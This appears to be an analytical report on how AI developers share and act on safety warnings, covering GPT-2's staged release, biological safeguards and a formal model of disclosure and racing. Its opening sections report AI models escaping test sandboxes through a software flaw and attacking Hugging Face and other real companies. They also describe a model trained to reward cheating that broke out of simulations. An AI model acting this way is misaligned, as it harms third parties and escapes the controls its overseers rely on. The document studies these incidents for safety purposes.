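Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were already demanding more information. The day before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions by saying that the company was still investigating. One question in the article was how the model had rationalized its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report "for everyone" but gave no date. An update on July 28 named the outside software whose flaw the models had used to get online, so other companies running it could check their own systems.

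OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* 36 days after the first disclosure, on August 26. In an accompanying summary, OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to tasks its models couldn't solve. Before the incident, the models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks they discussed in their messages. Models were also more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems when OpenAI ran the same test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. Both findings could help a rival, because they suggest removing impossible tasks and taking particular care with tests run without the usual protections.

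Anthropic thanked OpenAI for sharing details of the Hugging Face incident and used them, along with the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude, to build simulations. It ran these on a model that it had deliberately trained on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated companies. Anthropic also ran several of its public models through the same simulations, and none behaved as badly. Simulations are weak evidence of what the models would do elsewhere, but these show that a developer can use a rival's detailed report to test its own models.

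The two-stage disclosure was probably better than waiting for a complete account. Anthropic needed only the preliminary version to find its first three incidents, and waiting for the report would have delayed it by five weeks. But early accounts can be wrong. Anthropic blamed its haste to disclose for missing the fourth incident and for some of its first conclusions. A rival should start searching as soon as it hears a preliminary warning, then revise the search as more details come out.

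### The outside investigations

Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies ways to keep AI systems under control), investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved. OpenAI announced their involvement on July 29, and they published their own report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI confirm what the models had done on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks.

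Separate publication makes the warning easier to trust because other developers don't have to rely on OpenAI's description of its own failures. The account may still be incomplete, since outside investigators depend on the company for access. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some matters after both reports came out.

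Anthropic moved more slowly. When Anthropic published its findings on July 30, it was in discussions with METR. It was still planning the review at the end of August and announced a signed agreement in September. The fairly generous terms let METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and let Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. The first phase lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

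Preparing records for METR led Anthropic to find its fourth incident before the investigation began. Because METR is involved in both investigations, an outside group can also compare the two companies' failures using evidence they would not normally share with each other.

### Disagreement over how serious the incidents were

Anthropic took OpenAI's disclosure as a warning that its own tests might have leaked, but it did not accept that its incidents were as worrying as OpenAI's. Its July 30 post praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed several differences, including that Anthropic's models had used an open connection instead of breaking out through an unknown flaw, and that its newest model had stopped when it realized the target was real. Anthropic concluded that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, meaning a model's tendency to act as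 its developers intend.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty set-up. Its researchers had replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the targets were real did little to change the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the harmful software. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still held that the models had pursued only the tasks they were given and that this was not a new kind of misbehaviour.

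This brought Anthropic closer to OpenAI, which by then was calling its own incident a "warning shot" for the world. The warning prompted Anthropic to investigate, but experiments on its own models changed its judgement, so this is more a case of independent agreement than of deference.

Google took the mildest view. It argued that the incidents weren't misalignment, because Gemini had stopped each time it realized it was inside a real company's systems, and that they had done no damage and didn't require disclosure. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that Gemini reportedly took no information. These are real differences from the worst of Anthropic's cases. But Google also compared the model to an ethical hacker in a bug bounty programme, in which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems and pay them for what they find.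 That comparison is weak because there is no sign that the three companies had invited Gemini.

OpenAI's head of alignment, Kai Chen, favoured a much lower bar for disclosure. According to 凤凰网科技, Chen told The Wall Street Journal that a finding needn't have caused harm or revealed a wider pattern to be worth sharing. By that standard, Google should have spoken up in July. Google had seen OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclose by early August, but it did not follow their example.

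Politicians also refused to dismiss the incidents as set-up errors. In an August 7 letter to Meta, Sen. Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable when the stakes were so high.

The companies' precautions were more alike than their opinions. OpenAI paused one stage of training for the models it was preparing to release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind while it checked its safeguards. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, along with some higher-risk training, for several weeks, and had resumed most of this by August 31. Casar asked whether Anthropic would also hold back comparable training until METR had finished.

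In one respect, Anthropic acted on OpenAI's experience without having had the same failure. None of its models had needed to break out of a sealed test, because the connection was already open. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure still showed that it should strengthen the test environments themselves. It moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation and used its own unreleased models to look for ways out.

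## When a leader calls a capability dangerous, do followers take the same precautions?

Developers near the frontier have sometimes taken similar precautions within months of a leader's warning, but their published reasons are mostly based on tests of their own models. Most developers further behind have announced no comparable precautions. The clearest case of someone holding back because of a leader's concern dates from 2019, and it turned out that his attempt to build the dangerous model had failed.

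### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, which was impressive for a language model in February 2019. OpenAI trained four versions, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It released the smallest version in February, the next two in May and August, and the largest nine months after the first, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI called the decision to delay the larger versions an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong decision. It knew that other researchers could copy the model, and hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss what people should publish.

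Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, tried to copy the largest version using computing power that Google lent him. He spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on it. On June 6, he posted an essay announcing that he would publish his model on July 1 and inviting readers to change his mind. On June 13, he announced that he wouldn't publish it.

*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong that borrows the title of Leahy's second essay, quotes his account of that week. Three OpenAI employees talked to him for about an hour and told him more about the possible dangers, but he "still wasn't really convinced to not release". Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, then made a different argument, that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and by then researchers would need to be in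 the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns, including those that later proved wrong. Leahy accepted this argument but stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2.

Leahy took the leader's precaution without adopting its view of the danger. He followed a norm he thought worth having, which isn't deference in the strict sense. A commenter on the LessWrong post suspected that attention from prestigious people had swayed Leahy more than their arguments. The post's author replied that the hour with OpenAI hadn't changed Leahy's decision, which is decent evidence against the simplest version of that theory.

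Leahy also gave up less than he had expected. OpenAI helped him measure his copy's *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019) reports a perplexity of 44 on Wikipedia text, meaning the copy was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 44 equally likely words. OpenAI's model had a perplexity of 19. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, his copy had 109 and OpenAI's model had 9. Leahy thought his copy was probably less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. But he also believed that its flaws were easy to fix and that others could use his copy as a shortcut.

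Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University made the opposite choice. In *OpenGPT-2*, they published a copy of the largest version of GPT-2 when OpenAI had released only the three smaller ones. Their copy had similar perplexity to the original on most datasets. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, but two master's students with no experience of language modelling had copied it with about $50,000 worth of computing. They also thought that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

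The Brown team published after trying several times to ask OpenAI's researchers about technical details and never getting through. Leahy, who did get a conversation, held back. Two cases can't show that the conversation made the difference, especially since Shlegeris was the one who changed Leahy's mind, but offering one is a precaution that takes only an hour of staff time.

Solaiman and colleagues list several other developers that were cautious that year. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released GROVER, a similar model, in stages. Hugging Face kept some internal models private. AI21, an Israeli company, pointed out that its demonstration used a model no larger than those already public. This was an early example of the comparisons with other models that companies later wrote into their safety frameworks. OpenAI compiled the list to defend its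 own policy, so it probably over-represents developers that agreed. The restraint was also only partial, since the Brown team built its copy from GROVER's code.

OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2. It saw people discussing misuse on public forums, but attributed this to press coverage of its announcement, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. By 2024, anyone could train a comparable model for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

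### Biological safeguards in 2025

As a precaution, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards in May 2025 than any of its earlier models had. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company's policy required these safeguards for any model it couldn't place far enough below the threshold, and allowed it to apply them early. Anthropic added *classifiers*, separate models that scan requests and answers as they pass and block a narrow class of information about weapons. It also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, to slow down anyone trying to steal the weights. Anthropic hoped its detailed report would help other developers build similar protections.

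OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on June 18, that it expected its upcoming models to reach "High" capability, its threshold for meaningful help to novices. It added that not all organizations would take the same precautions. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported this warning alongside the precautions Anthropic had taken the month before.

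On July 17, 2025, ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks, became the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in biology. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company admitted that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that threshold, but said it was acting because its earlier models were already "on the cusp" and a series of small improvements could carry a model past it. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way in August.

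The test results alone don't explain why OpenAI acted in July. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, noted that the agent performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had placed o3 below High. SecureBio, an outside group, found a larger gap on ten very hard biology questions, where the agent got four right and o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours almost any other model. Seven other experts thought the agent could help people with laboratory experience considerably, though its mistakes could still set semi-experienced users back by months. OpenAI therefore had to judge ambiguous evidence, and Anthropic's example could have influenced its decision.

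Google DeepMind followed on August 1. Its rules set an alert threshold below each "critical capability level" to give early warning. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the company needed more study to decide whether it had reached the critical level. Meanwhile, the company added safeguards against dangerous answers, monitored for misuse and tested how easily people could get round these measures. It did not change the security of the model's weights, because that already met the standard its framework required.

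xAI took longer to explain itself. It released Grok 4 on July 9, and on July 17 Fortune (2025) was reporting on the absence of a safety report. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on August 20, describes filters against help with biological and chemical weapons across all the company's products. xAI justified the biological filters with its own test results:

- On BioLP-Bench, the test on laboratory protocols, Grok 4 scored 47% through the interface for business customers, against 38% for human experts.
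- On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories, it scored 60%, against 22% for experts.

xAI didn't mention Anthropic or OpenAI as a reason, and it described no new protection for the model's weights. That could point to imitation, but xAI's scores gave it a good reason of its own to add the filters.

Meta doesn't appear to have announced comparable biological safeguards that year. It updated its safety framework in July, but the Future of Life Institute found that it hadn't revised Llama 4 Maverick's system card to match. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which had no public frameworks, don't appear to have announced such safeguards either. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organizations with frameworks in October 2025, and Shanghai AI Lab was the only Chinese one. Some of these developers may have judged that their models weren't capable enough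 to need extra safeguards, but they published too little for outsiders to check.

Anthropic had said it might remove or adjust the new protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. Doing so would have helped show whether any follower was deferring to Anthropic, but the company launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same standard later that year. OpenAI also kept its precautions and was still treating new models as High in biology in 2026.

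### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic raised a stronger alarm about hacking on April 7, 2026, when it announced Project Glasswing and limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations. Ding notes that Anthropic also published summaries of the model's benchmark results and privately gave details of unrepaired flaws to those who could fix them. Competitors could see how capable the model was without learning which flaws were open to attack.

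OpenAI expanded its trusted-access programme soon afterwards, but this is weak evidence that it was responding to the warning, because the programme had been running since February. OpenAI had evidently already decided that some users should get access to hacking tools that others shouldn't, and a company with such a programme will probably expand it as its models improve.

The timing is weak evidence of influence if OpenAI was likely to expand the programme anyway. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of an expansion that spring was 60% without any influence from Anthropic's warning and 90% with it. An observer who thought influence was 50% likely should raise that only to 60% after seeing the expansion. If the programme had not existed before April, and the chance of starting one was 10% without the warning and 90% with its influence, the same observer should move to 90%.

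It is also unclear whether the expansion was a precaution. Checking who uses a model is stricter than selling it to everyone, but expanding access gives more people the same capability. OpenAI might have been protecting defenders, competing with Glasswing for their business, or both. If one company copied restricted access from the other, Anthropic could as easily have copied OpenAI as the reverse.

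Google's precautions against hacking also predate the warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks in 2025, and Google responded with extra safeguards and more frequent tests. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is dated February 19, 2026 on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page. In that card, Google reported that the new model was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the critical level, and that the company was keeping its safeguards in place. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' documents, reproduces the passage.

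xAI published *Grok 4.20 System Card* (xAI, 2026) on the same day as Anthropic's announcement. It assessed the model's hacking ability under its own framework, so it can't have added that assessment in response to an announcement made that day. In August 2025, xAI had decided that Grok 4 needed only its ordinary refusals in this area, because AI models were still much worse than human professionals at complete attacks. It had, however, put special filters on biology.

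Outsiders can't easily tell when each rival matched Mythos Preview, because the companies use different hacking tests and thresholds. OpenAI's models were clearly capable of hacking by July, when they broke into Hugging Face. By then OpenAI was asking security teams to apply for access to its hacking-capable models, a restriction broadly similar to Anthropic's. It started that programme in February, which suggests it would have restricted access even without Anthropic's example, though this isn't known.

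### Moonshot's Kimi models in 2026

Moonshot, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, changed its approach between July and October 2026. It released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Before it published them, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model's hacking ability and published a preliminary assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

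According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 was far worse than the leading American models at turning flaws in Chrome into working attacks, but better than any other open-weight model. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with such work. The agencies also gave it a foothold in a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network, where it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. Moonshot later published the model's weights.

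Three months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, Moonshot made Kimi K3, a weaker model that was still useful for hacking, available to everyone. Moonshot could have believed Anthropic's warning and still judged that Kimi K3 was too weak to need the same treatment. But that judgment would not explain why Kimi K3 helped with attacks so readily, since training it to refuse would have been a less drastic precaution than withholding it.

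Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was released on October 23. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the stated purpose is to limit misuse. Moonshot doesn't appear to have publicly linked the change to Anthropic's warning or to the government tests. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) dates the release of the weights to November 4.

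Removing material from the training data suits an open-weight developer better than restricted access or removable filters. If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it, which takes data, skill and computing power. However, one attacker who succeeds can share the result with others.

The change reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement over that model. This was a real sacrifice for a company that competes on test scores, but the model it released was still much better at hacking than the previous one.

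### What the four cases have in common

| Leader's alarm | Follower | What it did | Reason it gave | Had it reached the capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays GPT-2, 2019 | GROVER's developers | Released their model in stages | Possible misuse, after their own study of the threats | Yes, roughly |
| | Leahy | Planned to publish a copy, then withheld it | Respect for others' safety concerns | No |
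| | Brown University team | Published a copy | Easy to copy and useful for detection | Yes, roughly |
| Anthropic protects Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | OpenAI | Applied High safeguards on July 17 | Its earlier models were close to the threshold | Unsure |
| | Google DeepMind | Added safeguards by August 1 | Its model reached an alert threshold | Unsure |
| | xAI | Described new filters by August 20 | Its model outscored experts | High test scores, but no verdict on a threshold |
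| | Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | No comparable announcement found | – | Unknown |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | OpenAI | Expanded a programme begun in February | No public link to the warning | Unclear in April |
| | Google DeepMind | Had safeguards in place before the warning | Earlier models reached an alert threshold | Not in February |
| | Moonshot, July | Published Kimi K3's weights | None found | No |
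| | Moonshot, October | Removed attack material from training | To limit misuse | Closer, but hard to compare |

Four cases are a small sample, and two of them concern the same danger. The table covers about a dozen decisions, several by the same companies, and some of the followers were leaders by other measures. These cases are also well known because someone made an announcement. A company that quietly cancelled a release after reading a rival's system card might be the best example of deference, but outsiders would probably never hear of it.

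Equal capability explains much of the pattern in 2025, because the companies that added biological safeguards had models near the top. Grok 4, for example, scored higher than OpenAI's o3 on all four general benchmarks in the comparison Google DeepMind published with Deep Think. OpenAI also seems to have started work on its safeguards before Anthropic's announcement. It launched them only eight weeks after Anthropic launched its own, even though they depended on biologists preparing test data, experts attacking the system and staff reviewing suspicious conversations. By June 18, OpenAI already had early versions running on o3 and other models.

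Some of the agreement may come from shared tests. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all used virology questions from SecureBio, so similar models would have led to similar warnings at about the same time even if no company copied another. Any flaw in those questions would also have affected all three companies. Every model OpenAI tested on its version of the questions, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%, so a high score on that version couldn't show that the 2025 models had become newly dangerous.

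Moonshot may have been responding to evaluators. Two governments had reported publicly that Kimi K3 would help with attacks, and Moonshot's next major release addressed that danger. Their report is a more direct explanation than Anthropic's announcement six months earlier, because it concerned Moonshot's own model. But nothing public confirms that the report prompted the change, and Moonshot may have already planned it.

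Regulation is a better explanation for the dates of some documents than for the choice of safeguards. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, the day after Google published its card for Deep Think. xAI's card and risk management framework are both dated August 20, and the card covers the versions xAI was selling in the EU. The rules may have encouraged xAI to publish, but they don't explain Anthropic's protections in May or OpenAI's warning in June.

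Customers give developers another reason to behave alike. Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4 through its cloud service, warned buyers that the model had scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests than other models it offered in the same way. That warning could lose xAI customers even if the company gave no weight to Anthropic's views on biological risk. By 2026, xAI was advertising Grok 4.6 as the strongest model tested at refusing disguised and hazardous biological tasks while still completing routine work. xAI presumably thought these refusals would help sell the model.

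Imitation is hardest to rule out in how much proof companies required before acting. Within about ten weeks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added biological safeguards to a model without establishing that it had crossed the relevant threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have borrowed Anthropic's rule of acting before the evidence was conclusive, even though they relied on their own test results. But all three could no longer rule out the danger with their tests, and a cautious company could have adopted the same rule on its own.

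## Why might a developer withhold a warning, and can a warning speed up a rival?

A developer that discovers a danger may keep quiet because a warning can reveal how advanced its research is. A rival that learns it is behind may respond with *pursuit*, speeding up its own research to catch up. In Ding's formal model, published in November 2026, the most advanced developers withhold warnings most often, and followers can take little reassurance from silence. Voluntary warnings still make accidents less likely in the model, as long as outside rewards for issuing them aren't too large. There is no clear public case of a safety warning causing pursuit, but at least one AI company has reacted within a day to news of a competitor's progress.

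### How the model works

Ding's model has one developer that may issue a warning (the sender) and one competitor (the rival). Events happen in this order:

1. The sender tests its model and privately learns whether it has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its research is *advanced*, meaning that it has passed a technical milestone but the rival could still catch up.
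2. The sender learns what a warning would cost to prepare, for instance in outside validation and in removing details that attackers could use.
3. If the sender has evidence, it issues a public warning or stays silent. If it has none, it can only stay silent, because it can't fake the evidence.
4. After a warning, defenders take a protective step, such as repairing the vulnerable software. The rival either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up, perhaps by bringing forward a training run.

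A warning proves that the hazard exists and contains nothing about the sender's progress. But the rival can infer that the sender is more likely to be advanced, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of senders that find a hazard are advanced, compared with 10% of those that don't.

The rival's gain from speeding up, compared with keeping to its schedule, is

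*v* − *c* − *hr*

where *v* is the commercial value of moving early, *c* is the cost of hurrying, and *h* is an extra cost that applies only if the hazard is real (*r* is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't). The rival bears this extra cost because rushing ahead with a dangerous technology makes an accident more likely, and the accident would hurt both companies.

A sender with evidence of a hazard gets *b* − *k* if it warns and 0 if it doesn't, and it loses *K* if the rival speeds up. Both *v* and *K* depend on whether the sender is advanced (H) or not (L).

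| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the sender's tests reveal a hazard | 0.2 |
| *q* | Chance that a sender with a hazard is advanced | 0.7 |
| *q*<sub>0</sub> | Chance that a sender without a hazard is advanced | 0.1 |
| *v*<sub>H</sub>, *v*<sub>L</sub> | Value to the rival of moving early against an advanced or a less advanced sender | 10 and 0 |
| *c* | Direct cost of speeding up, plus the accident risk it adds even without a hazard | 3 |
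| *h* | Extra accident cost of speeding up when the hazard is real | 3 |
| *b* | Sender's return from warning: its own benefit from the defenders' work, plus any outside reward | Varies |
| *k* | Sender's cost of preparing the warning | Anywhere from 0 to 12, all equally likely |
| *K*<sub>H</sub>, *K*<sub>L</sub> | Loss to an advanced or a less advanced sender if the rival speeds up | 3 and 1 |

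Most of the results follow from two of these assumptions. One is that the rival has more to gain from hurrying when the sender is advanced, because the market is still open and the rival would otherwise lose it. The other is that the rival's pursuit hurts an advanced sender more, because that sender has a lead to lose.

### When a warning triggers pursuit

Without any news, the rival in the example would lose by speeding up. It thinks there is a 22% chance that the sender is advanced, so moving early is worth 2.2 on average. Subtracting 3 for speeding up and 0.6 for the one-in-five chance of a hazard leaves an expected loss of 1.4.

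A warning makes the rival certain that the hazard exists, so its expected loss from speeding up rises to 6. But the warning also makes the rival think the sender is more likely to be advanced. If every sender with a hazard issued a warning, 70% of warnings would come from advanced senders, and moving early would be worth 7. The rival would then gain 1 by speeding up, even though it fully believed the warning.

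The rival's decision therefore depends on how likely it thinks it is that a sender that has issued a warning is advanced. Speeding up pays only if that probability is at least

*u* = (*c* + *h* − *v*<sub>L</sub>) / (*v*<sub>H</sub> − *v*<sub>L</sub>)

which is 6/10, or 60%, in the example. Ding proves that warnings trigger pursuit at least some of the time if *q* is greater than *u*, and never if it isn't. In other words, pursuit requires dangerous findings to be a strong enough sign of progress to outweigh the danger they reveal. If weak and strong developers found hazards equally often, a warning would only make the rival more careful.

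### Why advanced developers report less often

Let *x* be the chance that the rival speeds up after a warning. A sender warns if its return, *b*, covers both the cost of the warning, *k*, and the expected loss from pursuit, *Kx*, which means *k* is no more than *b* − *Kx*. Since *k* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12, the sender reports a share of hazards equal to (*b* − *Kx*)/12. Advanced senders have the larger *K*, so they report less often whenever there is any chance of pursuit.

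Suppose the return from warning is 4. If the rival never sped up after warnings, both kinds of sender would report a third of their hazards, and 70% of warnings would come from advanced senders. The rival would then want to speed up after every warning. But if it did, advanced senders would report only 1 hazard in 12, while the others would report 1 in 4. Only about 44% of warnings would then come from advanced senders, too few to make speeding up worthwhile.

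The only stable outcome is in between. The rival speeds up just often enough that exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced senders, and at that point it doesn't mind whether it speeds up or not. The probability of pursuit is *b*/*b*†, where

*b*† = *K*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*<sub>H</sub> − *K*<sub>L</sub>) / (*q* − *u*)

This comes to 6.6 in the example. With a return of 4, the rival speeds up after 60.61% of warnings, and advanced senders report 18.18% of their hazards, compared with 28.28% for other senders. If two senders have the same evidence and each would lose 3 by preparing a warning, the advanced one stays silent because it will accept a loss of at most 2.18, while the other warns because its limit is 3.39.

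The 60.61% needs interpretation, because companies don't decide at random whether to start a training run. Ding also works out a version in which rivals differ in their private costs of speeding up, for instance because some have spare computing power. In that version, the probability of pursuit is the chance that the sender faces a rival with low enough costs. Advanced senders still report less often.

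Research on drug companies offers some evidence that competition affects what firms disclose. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* found that when a competitor's drug won approval, a firm became 13% less likely to report its own clinical trial results. Trial results describe the quality of a drug, so they are closer to safety findings than most commercial secrets are. The study doesn't test Ding's claim that leaders are the most secretive.

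### What happens when someone rewards warnings

In the model, paying developers to report hazards produces more warnings, but it also makes each warning more likely to prompt a rival to speed up. A higher reward persuades more developers to report, and the increase is proportionally larger among the advanced ones. Warnings would then become a stronger sign of progress, so the rival speeds up more often, which leads some of the advanced developers to withhold their warnings again.

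Doubling the return from 2 to 4, for example, doubles the share of hazards that each kind of sender reports and raises the chance of pursuit after each warning from 30% to 61%, so pursuit becomes four times as common overall. The share of warnings that come from advanced senders stays at 60%, so a regulator that checked only the number and quality of warnings would think the reward was working well. If rivals have different costs, this share rises, but by less than it would if the rivals didn't adjust.

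Whether the extra warnings make anyone safer depends on how much the defenders achieve. In the example, their work after a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, and pursuit raises it by 4. A warning therefore reduces risk on average only if the chance of pursuit is below 75%. The chance reaches that level when the return is 4.95, and pursuit becomes certain at 6.6. Ding compares returns of 4 and 7:

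| | Return of 4 | Return of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards that advanced senders report | 18.18% | 33.33% |
| Hazards that other senders report | 28.28% | 50.00% |
| Warnings that come from advanced senders | 60.00% | 60.87% |
| Warnings that trigger pursuit | 60.61% | 100% |
| Change in the probability of an accident (percentage points) | −0.0244 | +0.0767 |

The changes in the last row are tiny compared with the 3.6% chance of an accident without any warnings, partly because most projects have no hazard to report. Even the best possible return, 2.475, lowers the probability by only 0.0394 points. The numbers are invented, so they can't show how large the effects would be in practice, but they do show that too large a reward can do harm and that the harm would be hard to detect.

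In the example, compulsory publication would be worse than any of these rewards. All senders with a hazard would have to report it, so 70% of reports would come from advanced senders and the rival would always speed up. By Ding's figures, the probability of an accident would rise by 0.2 percentage points. This result depends on publication, since the rival would learn nothing from a rule that required confidential reports to defenders.

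### Warning defenders without telling the rival

Ding also lets the sender warn defenders through a confidential channel that the rival can't see. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, by contrast, keeps warnings from the public but delivers them to competitors.

In the example, a confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it lowers the probability of an accident by 2 points instead of 3, and the sender's return is 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced sender gives up only 0.25 by reporting privately, and avoids a loss of 3 if the rival would have sped up after a public warning. It will therefore go public only if the chance of the rival speeding up is at most 0.25/3, or 8.33%. The rival can't speed up more often than that, because advanced senders would then stop warning publicly and the rival would gain nothing by speeding up after a public warning.

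Adding the option to warn privately cuts pursuit after a public warning from 60.61% to 8.33%. Advanced senders report 31.25% of their hazards, with about two-thirds of those reports made publicly, and other senders report 32.64%, all publicly. The reduction in accident probability grows more than sixfold, to 0.1593 points.

Using both channels works better than using either alone. With only the confidential channel, the reduction would be 0.125 points, because fewer defenders would hear about each hazard. These gains assume that nothing leaks, but a private warning to hundreds of software maintainers would probably leak.

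### What silence tells a follower

Ding's figures suggest that a follower can't safely assume a leader would have disclosed any danger it found. The following calculation isn't in the paper, but it uses the paper's numbers for a return of 4 and no confidential channel.

Out of 1,000 senders, 200 find a hazard. Of these, 140 are advanced and report 18.18% of the time, producing about 25 warnings. The other 60 report 28.28% of the time, producing about 17. That leaves 958 silent senders, 158 of them hiding a hazard. The chance that a silent sender has found a hazard is therefore about 16.5%, compared with 20% before the follower noticed the silence.

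Silence is weak evidence of safety because senders report only about a fifth of the hazards they find. They would have to report about 56% to bring the chance of a hidden hazard down to 10%. Advanced senders, whose knowledge a follower would most like to have, account for about 73% of the hidden hazards, slightly more than their 70% share of all hazards.

Most silent senders here have found nothing, so it would be a mistake to assume the worst of all of them, as Milgrom's buyers do. Adding the confidential channel barely helps a follower without access to it, because the chance of a hazard after no public warning is still about 15.9%.

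These percentages would change with different inputs. But a follower that relies on a leader's silence needs a reason to think the leader reports most of what it finds, and voluntary reporting doesn't provide one.

### When voluntary warnings make accidents less likely

In Ding's model, if nobody rewards the sender for warning, voluntary warnings always lower the probability of an accident, even though some of them trigger pursuit by a rival.

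The argument relies on the sender's own interest in avoiding an accident. Without an outside reward, the sender's only benefit from a warning is that defenders make an accident less likely. The drawbacks are the work of preparing the warning, the commercial damage from pursuit and the accident risk that pursuit adds. The sender will warn only if the benefit is at least as large as the drawbacks combined. The benefit must then be larger than the added accident risk alone, so the warning makes an accident less likely overall.

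In the example, the return from an unrewarded warning is 0.75. The rival speeds up after about 11% of warnings, and the probability of an accident falls by 0.0202 points. The best reward would achieve a larger reduction, because the sender ignores the harm an accident would do to everyone else and so warns too rarely without a reward.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions that may not hold for AI companies. It requires that:

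- *The sender gets no reward from outside.* Ding counts publicity and legal protection as rewards. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement certainly brought it publicity, so the guarantee may not cover the case that opens the paper.
- *One accident threatens everyone in the same way.* If a warning mostly protected the sender's own customers while pursuit endangered other people, the sender could benefit from a warning that made the world less safe.
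- *There is only one rival.* With several, the sender would have to predict how all of them would respond to the warning and to each other.
- *The rival accepts the evidence.* A rival that doubted the danger might notice the progress and ignore the reason for caution.

Whether a warning speeds up the rival also depends on the sender's lead being small enough to close. If the rival has no hope of catching up, news of the sender's progress makes hurrying less attractive. Another simplification is that warnings in the model contain no direct information about progress, whereas Anthropic's came with benchmark results.

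Developers might also never send unrewarded warnings. When the return is at most *K*<sub>L</sub>, as in the unrewarded example (0.75 against 1), the model has a second possible outcome in which nobody warns. Every sender expects the rival to treat a warning as proof of an advanced project and speed up, so they all stay silent and nobody learns whether the fear was justified.

Ding gives a reason to dismiss this outcome. Less advanced senders have less to lose from pursuit, so they would warn in more circumstances. A rival that received an unexpected warning should therefore infer that it came from a less advanced sender. The reasoning is valid, but executives who have just heard that a competitor's model is dangerous may find it hard to reason this way.

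### When news of progress discourages a rival

Older models of research races often predict the opposite, that a company can slow its rivals by revealing its progress. Whether this slows them depends mainly on how far behind they are.

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) studies two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. More effort brings breakthroughs sooner but costs more. Once its rival has a breakthrough, a firm with none works less hard because it is less likely to win, while a firm that already has one works harder because the next breakthrough will decide the race.

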